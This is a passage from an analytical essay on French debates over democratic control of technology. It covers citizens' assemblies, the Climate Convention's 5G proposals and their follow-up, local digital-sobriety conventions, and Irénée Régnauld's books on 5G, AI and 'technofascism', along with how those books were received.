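How well a citizens' assembly works depends on the draw and on the hearings. Drawing lots brings in people who would never attend a public meeting and whose careers or contracts don't depend on the outcome. But it doesn't make them competent or representative of the country. Escoubès and Proriol call the representativeness of such groups illusory, and a group of 150, let alone twenty, may easily leave out small minorities. Members also have unequal influence. In Metropolitics, a reviewer of a book critical of participatory democracy finds its verdict a little severe, but notes a large body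 of research on how participatory democracy excludes people, partly because deliberation favours those with the most verbal and cultural resources. Benayoun has since called for paying participants, which might at least help some of them to attend.

Citizens' assemblies learn from expert hearings, but somebody has to choose the experts. The Climate Convention had a governance committee, and Fourniau's *Gouverner une assemblée citoyenne ?* frames its role as a choice between an assembly that governs itself and one that outsiders steer. In an assembly on 5G, lay members can judge whether the unequal service that network slicing could bring is fair. But they can't raise the question if they have never heard of slicing, so it would matter a great deal whether the committee invited an engineer who mentioned it.

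Barbin goes further than Régnauld and Benayoun in defending lay people. In *La démocratie des techniques* (2024), she rejects the idea that the public's alleged incompetence justifies leaving technology to experts. Deprez summarises her criticism of the "deficit model", in which experts present the facts to an uninformed public as neutrally as they can. The model assumes that facts can be cleanly separated from values, but Barbin thinks that technical norms are always social norms too. Home washing machines, for example, suit the needs of nuclear families. Engineers know more than other people about how to build one, but they have no special authority on how households should live.

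Barbin therefore wants citizens to take part in innovation as early as possible, and also in scientific research. They would help choose the goals, topics and permissible methods, but not the results. Some scientists find this extreme. She replies that research priorities concern the whole of society, so it is unclear why a minority of scientists should set them. She adds that politics already steers research, as anyone who has applied for funding knows, so the issue is how to make that steering more democratic.

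The second reply is stronger because it rules out the objector's alternative, a science free of politics. But Barbin argues against people who would exclude citizens, whereas Bortzmeyer writes that citizens obviously have to decide, and asks how. Barbin shows that expertise is not enough to settle what a technology is for, but not how much people have to know before voting on it. Choosing which research methods to allow, for instance, would take a fair amount of study.

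### What became of the Climate Convention's proposals

Régnauld asked for "real powers" because he thought the government had treated the Climate Convention with contempt. He said the government was breaking its word and disregarding the citizens' work by going ahead with 5G, which made people wonder what conventions were for. However, the 5G request was one of many proposals, and the record on the others is not as bad.

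Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that 20% of the Convention's recommendations had been implemented and another 51% in a modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation, and it responded better to detailed recommendations than to vague ones. The Convention also put some ideas on the agenda that had been absent from the established political debate.

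Whether 71% is a good score depends on how the measures were modified. Terra Nova's *Un Parlement des citoyens pour la démocratie du 21e siècle* (2022) is much more negative, concluding that the measures were very largely unpicked. Both accounts can be true. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. That measure counts as modified, although it still allows many of the flights the members wanted to end.

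Political reluctance is only part of the explanation. According to Renaissance Numérique's *Le numérique peut-il inspirer notre démocratie ?* (2022), most of the proposals were not legally admissible as written. Some concerned European law, some conflicted with the constitution, and others duplicated existing rules or needed no legal text. This is surprising given how much lawyers helped, and it shows the practical importance of Bortzmeyer's point about knowledge, since citizens may know exactly what they want but not which authority can grant it. It also makes Macron's promise look reckless. Courant treats the episode as a warning about a state making a promise it cannot keep.

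In the interview, Régnauld doesn't say exactly what he means by "real powers". A modest version would leave the decision with elected politicians but bind them to a procedure. Giraudet (2022) and the other researchers who observed the Convention recommend that the authorities commit more firmly to how they will follow up an assembly's proposals. The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks the Convention already had more power than that. In DemNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, she says that Macron delegated to it the prime minister's power to propose laws, so its members were in effect citizen legislators. If so, their power depended on the president, and they had no recourse when he stopped honouring the arrangement.

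The most ambitious version of a citizens' assembly is a chamber of parliament. The political scientist John Gastil and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright propose a legislature with one elected chamber and another drawn by lot, an idea discussed in La Vie des idées (2019). Members drawn by lot would hold their powers by law, regardless of the president's opinion of them, but voters could never remove them. Lever warns in La Vie des idées (2023) that advocates often exaggerate what citizens' assemblies can offer, and that the assemblies aren't cheap to run. The Climate Convention alone cost several million euros.

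A whole chamber may be more than some decisions about technology need, and not enough for others. A power to suspend the 5G auction until the health agency had reported would have met the Convention's request, at least in part. But even the strongest chamber would have had no vote on self-checkouts, because they needed no law.

### Five towns discuss digital sobriety

A smaller experiment took the opposite approach and attached conventions to organisations that can themselves act on the proposals. The CNRS, the French national research organisation, ran it with the environment agency Ademe and the computing research institute Inria in Grenoble, Lyon, Mouans-Sartoux, Veynes and Angers. The subject was digital sobriety, meaning deliberate restraint in using digital technology.

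In each town, an institution such as a local authority, an association or a secondary school described its concerns about digital technology, what it had already done and what it wanted from the citizens. About twenty people then worked on the question over six sessions. Researchers from all over France, trained for the purpose, facilitated the discussions. The institution's representatives attended only to introduce themselves at the start and to hear the proposals at the end, so they could not steer the discussion.

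*Dispositif citoyen participatif pour déployer localement la sobriété numérique* (Badin, Berthoud and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 proposals under five themes, plus some others. The largest group, with fourteen proposals, aims to encourage new ways of imagining life with technology by appealing to the emotions. Seven proposals concern "digital de-escalation" (translated) for children and young adults, and four concern public spaces free of digital technology. The organisers recorded where each proposal stood in June 2026, the sort of tracking that observers of the Climate Convention had wanted.

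Les Verdoyantes, a group of cultural institutions around Grenoble, obtained €100,000 from Ademe to carry out some of the ideas. One of its members, the theatre L'Hexagone, hired a designer who can also code, and aimed to stop using commercial software suites by September 2026. Citizens had also suggested bringing back town criers to publicise shows. Damien Delacoux, a participant in Grenoble, left social media and stopped using mobile data when out. These effects are real, but the CNRS is reporting on its own project, and the money came from one of its partners.

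A convention on digital sobriety also starts from the view that people should use digital technology less, or at least differently. Françoise Berthoud, who led the project and co-facilitated three of the conventions, has worked for some twenty years on the environmental impact of digital technology. Participants were free to discuss the digital divide, and the hosts in Veynes, where some residents cannot manage online paperwork, saw it as closely tied to sobriety. But a resident who wanted faster networks and more online services would have had reason to feel that the organisers had already chosen a side.

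The conventions had the most effect when the organisation consulting citizens controlled what they were discussing, such as its own software. Laurent Deslattes, who handles digital policy for the Grenoble authorities, admits that a local authority can't regulate digital practices, many of which are private. Delacoux complains that he needs an identity app to log in to public services, and a Gmail address to download it from Google Play. The national government and Google could change this, but neither was among the institutions that consulted him.

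## Reception in France and Régnauld's later position

The first responses to *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* appeared in the last days before the 5G auction. On 22 September 2020, Alternatives Économiques ran an interview in which Régnauld made his own case, mostly about 5G. Bortzmeyer posted a review on 27 September. He agreed with the book's attack on the rhetoric of progress but had more reservations about its solutions.

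Bortzmeyer also placed the book between people who think the public is too stupid to have any say in technical choices and "archaic" people who oppose everything new on principle. He wrote that one might give up on democratic debate about technology when so many false claims are circulating, but that Régnauld and Benayoun refuse to. His praise is more for their attitude than for their proposals.

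Some later traces of the book are mere citations. The Conseil national du numérique, which advised the French government on digital policy, included it in a bibliography in 2021. La Fonda listed it as further reading below its account of the round table where Benayoun discussed self-checkouts. A reading list shows that its compiler thought a book relevant, and not much more. La Fonda's is particularly weak evidence, because Benayoun was one of the speakers and checked the text before publication. (It still gets the title and Régnauld's surname wrong.)

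Other coverage was more about Régnauld than the book. The podcast Trench Tech titled an episode "Irénée Régnauld: to arms, digital citizens!" (translated). In *On refait la Tech*, a column from that episode, Holubowicz asked whether people must adopt every new technology if nobody can stop progress. In 2026 the weekly Politis interviewed Régnauld about his latest book. Introducing him in that interview, *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, Lefèvre (2026) said he had already called for democratic control of technology in a 2024 history of space exploration, written with Arnaud Saint-Martin, a sociologist and left-wing member of parliament. The introduction doesn't mention *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part*, which had made the same demand four years before that history.

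### Benayoun on joining in earlier

La Fonda's account of the round table has no date. One speaker, Pierre-Antoine Marti, mentions Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google used from early 2023 to February 2024, so the discussion probably took place in that period.

Benayoun wants users to join the groups that think about technologies before a service goes online, with money set aside to pay them, because otherwise they won't be able to take part. The manufacturers that write mobile standards send salaried engineers to the meetings, while a cashier would have to give up a day's wages to discuss self-checkouts. Payment would reduce that inequality, but it wouldn't guarantee users a share in the decision. Companies already pay people to sit in focus groups without giving them one.

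Benayoun also dislikes the French habit of talking about *le numérique* ("the digital") as though it were one thing. She said the word causes confusion because the internet, AI, an office program and an administrative website are very different. This is similar to Bortzmeyer's objection that the 2020 book lumped separate struggles together. In her view, an unspoken obligation to be online does connect these technologies. Another speaker, Valérie Comblez, cited official figures for 2021 showing that 15.4% of people in France lacked basic digital skills or did not use the internet. Benayoun replied that skills are only part of the problem. That seems right, since training won't help someone book a residence-permit appointment that the state has not made available.

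She is not hostile to digital tools as such. She said they helped #MeToo and Black Lives Matter to organise, and helped disabled people who found it hard to attend demonstrations or meetings. She also pointed to popular-education groups, free-software developers and feminist groups that are reclaiming technical knowledge. These people take part in technology by making it, and they don't need the government to invite them. But this takes time and skill, so everyone else still needs a say in decisions.

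### From 5G to AI

Régnauld wrote *La sommation technologique* (a *sommation* is a formal order to comply) without Benayoun, and La Fabrique published it on 11 September 2026. He had been applying the earlier book's argument to AI for some time. In November 2025 his blog announced an interview in La Croix whose headline began "Artificial intelligence is a political question" (translated).

The book opens in February 2025 at the Paris summit on AI. By Régnauld's account, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the assembled leaders to remove anything slowing AI down, starting with Europe's digital regulations. The day before, Macron had announced €109 billion, most of it private money, for new data centres in France. Régnauld then criticises his own opening as too convenient. He argues that the dramatic clash between America and Europe hides an agreement, since all these leaders want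 to digitise everything, whatever the consequences.

This is recognisably the same complaint as in 2020, including the argument about lateness. AgoraVox's *La course à l'abîme* (2026), a reader's review of the new book, highlights the phrase "tyranny of lateness" (translated) and describes a call to adapt that has become an order to follow or disappear.

The first part of the book covers a new political setting, "technofascism" in France, where think tanks, entrepreneurs and investors combine enthusiasm for technology with authoritarian politics. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, stresses that Régnauld does not think fascism is built into digital technology. Régnauld sees an "ordinary fascisation of the State" (translated) that draws on things France already had, such as a habit of keeping files on people, growing police powers and tougher migration law. When Lefèvre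 asked him to define technofascism, he began with public systems that sort and monitor people.

With this distinction, Régnauld avoids the determinism he has always attacked. It also partly answers Bortzmeyer's complaint that he and Benayoun wrote as though technologies acted on their own, since here the actors are officials, investors and police forces. But in the introduction Régnauld still writes that these technologies "accelerate catastrophes" (translated) and militarise rivalries between states, the kind of wording Bortzmeyer warned about.

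### How Régnauld would take control

Roughly the last third of the new book returns to technical democracy and to Régnauld's aim of reducing some technology and deliberating openly on the purposes of the rest.

His case for reduction rests heavily on energy. He cites a 2025 report by the Shift Project, a French think tank on decarbonisation, which projects that European data centres' electricity use will rise from about 97 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 165 and 200 in 2030. By 2035 it could reach 290 to 369, raising their share of total consumption from around 2.5% to nearly 7.5%. The forecast deserves some of the suspicion Régnauld directed at forecasts of mobile traffic. But if it is even roughly right, somebody will have to decide which uses get the electricity, or it will be allocated by the market.

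Régnauld proposes several means, including trade unions. Unions fill a gap in the 2020 proposals by negotiating with employers over private decisions, such as installing self-checkouts or adopting a language model. However, they represent the workforce, and customers or people living next to a data centre may want something else.

He also wants public services and local authorities to lead discussion of what people need and how they use technology. But local control doesn't guarantee restraint. In his introduction, he notes that some cities, including ones run by ecologists, have welcomed data centres with a kind of fatalism, and he cites Bordeaux, where the green city council backed a huge project. A council may legitimately approve such a project, but its approval isn't really a democratic decision if it thinks it has no choice.

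There is also a right not to digitise certain activities, or to reverse their digitisation. This would help permit applicants in Seine-Saint-Denis if it came with a staffed counter and enough appointments. Otherwise, they would have to queue in person instead of searching a website that has no free slots.

The most radical proposal is to bring infrastructure into social ownership, under democratic control, where neither the market nor an authoritarian state can be trusted with it. Nothing in Régnauld's 2020 interview went this far, and France's experience with nuclear power should make him cautious. A state-owned company, EDF, ran the nuclear programme, but this did not give the public control over it. Régnauld recalls that protesters in the 1970s denounced "electro-fascism". In 1976 some of them camped near the site of the planned Superphénix reactor and demanded a genuine democratic debate.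 Several hundred riot police broke up the protest, and four people went to hospital. With AI, there is the further problem that French data centres mostly host systems imported from the United States, so citizens could own a data centre and still have no say over the models it runs.

The assembly drawn by lot, prominent in 2020, is missing from the means Régnauld lists in his introduction. He may have moved on from the idea after watching what happened to the Climate Convention. Unions and public ownership offer leverage that the Convention lacked, since they don't depend on a president keeping his word.

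### The argument with other critics

Régnauld devotes the middle of the book to what he calls an internal critique of technocriticism, a current of thought he openly belongs to. He wants to correct its weaknesses before opponents exploit them, and insists that he is not trying to discredit anyone.

One of Régnauld's targets is criticism that relies on AI not working. He borrows a distinction from the journalist Philippe Vion-Dury between "functionalist" criticism, which says that systems are ineffective, and "normative" criticism, which asks whether they are compatible with justice, autonomy and a good life. He thinks some functionalist criticism is already out of date, because the French use generative AI heavily and language models are changing tasks, the pace of work and the balance of power in many occupations. He expects people to remain locked into these systems even if a financial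 bubble bursts.

Régnauld is right that "it doesn't work" is no longer a serious general case against AI. It was always a risky basis for opposition, because each improvement in the product weakens the argument. But heavy use does not show that a product works well. If a welfare office bought a system that wrongly flagged claimants, pointing out its errors would still be the quickest way to stop it. He rejects only part of the criticism that AI doesn't work, which leaves room for such cases.

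He also criticises those who treat a halt or a moratorium as the only answer to AI and do not question the capitalist order that finances and directs it. This is compatible with his criticism of the government for dismissing the Convention's request to pause 5G. A moratorium provides time, but if the same companies face the same incentives when it ends, they will probably carry on as before.

A halt, however, can attract people who disagree about nearly everything else. Some may want to stop the training of more powerful systems because they look dangerous, yet have no objection to capitalism. Requiring them to accept Régnauld's economics first shrinks the coalition and makes any pause less likely. Régnauld's criticism works better as advice on what to do during a moratorium than as a reason to withhold support from people who want only a moratorium.

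Régnauld thinks a third group implicitly aims to break with industrial modernity. Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), the introduction to a video interview, describes this as a temptation to refuse all technology out of nostalgia for a supposedly natural world. The host, Manuel Cervera-Marzal, adds that some of this refusal turns into a reactionary ecology that attacks women and queer people as accomplices of technology. Régnauld is equally sceptical of the opposite strategy, left-wing accelerationism, which proposed to seize capitalism's technology and put it to better use. He sees no popular support for it and thinks it is irresponsible to bet on unlimited growth.

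Régnauld does credit the accelerationists with raising one good question, whether small, temporary spaces outside capitalism are enough. Protesters can occupy the site of a giant irrigation reservoir, but digital infrastructure is more scattered. A French campaign group counted about fifteen local fights against data centres in December 2025. Régnauld welcomes these fights but thinks they will fall short unless someone also challenges the decisions that create demand for data centres.

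### Replies to the new book

The 2026 book drew several interviews within two weeks, including ones in Hors Série, Politis and a podcast by Saliou (2026), *ECC #12 : Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*. Saliou presented the book as a guide to French debates on technology before the 2027 presidential election.

Guillaud reviewed the book favourably, praising Régnauld for rejecting the simplifications of both the "protech" and the "antitech" camps. Bortzmeyer had similarly placed the earlier book between two extremes. AgoraVox's pseudonymous reviewer was just as enthusiastic, but seems to have read the book as supporting an urgent retreat from digital technology. Régnauld does want a right to undo digitisation, but he also wants to keep and govern much of what exists, and his publisher's description dismisses the idea that anyone can simply opt out.

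On 29 October, two historians, Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026), published a critical reply, *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?*, in Terrestres, a review of radical ecology. They answer Régnauld's internal critique by returning to the foundations of technocriticism and the materiality of technologies. That emphasis raises a problem for his plan to give technologies better purposes, because a data centre's servers need metals and electricity whatever purpose people choose for them through deliberation. Régnauld's introduction does cover mining, water, electronic waste and the workers who label data, but it remains an open question how much technology would be left to assign to good purposes once people had taken those impacts into account.

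In a comment under the Hors Série interview, a viewer named Hervé Le Roux objected more bluntly that nuclear technology *is* intrinsically fascist, because it permits secrecy, demands extreme security at the expense of civil liberties and leaves control to a few engineers with ties to the army. Much of this describes how the French state chose to run its programme, which would support Régnauld's view that the harm comes from politics. But plutonium must be guarded under any government, so some of the secrecy and policing probably does come with the technology. If large AI systems likewise need a few very big operators, changing who owns them would still leave a small number of people with a great deal of power.
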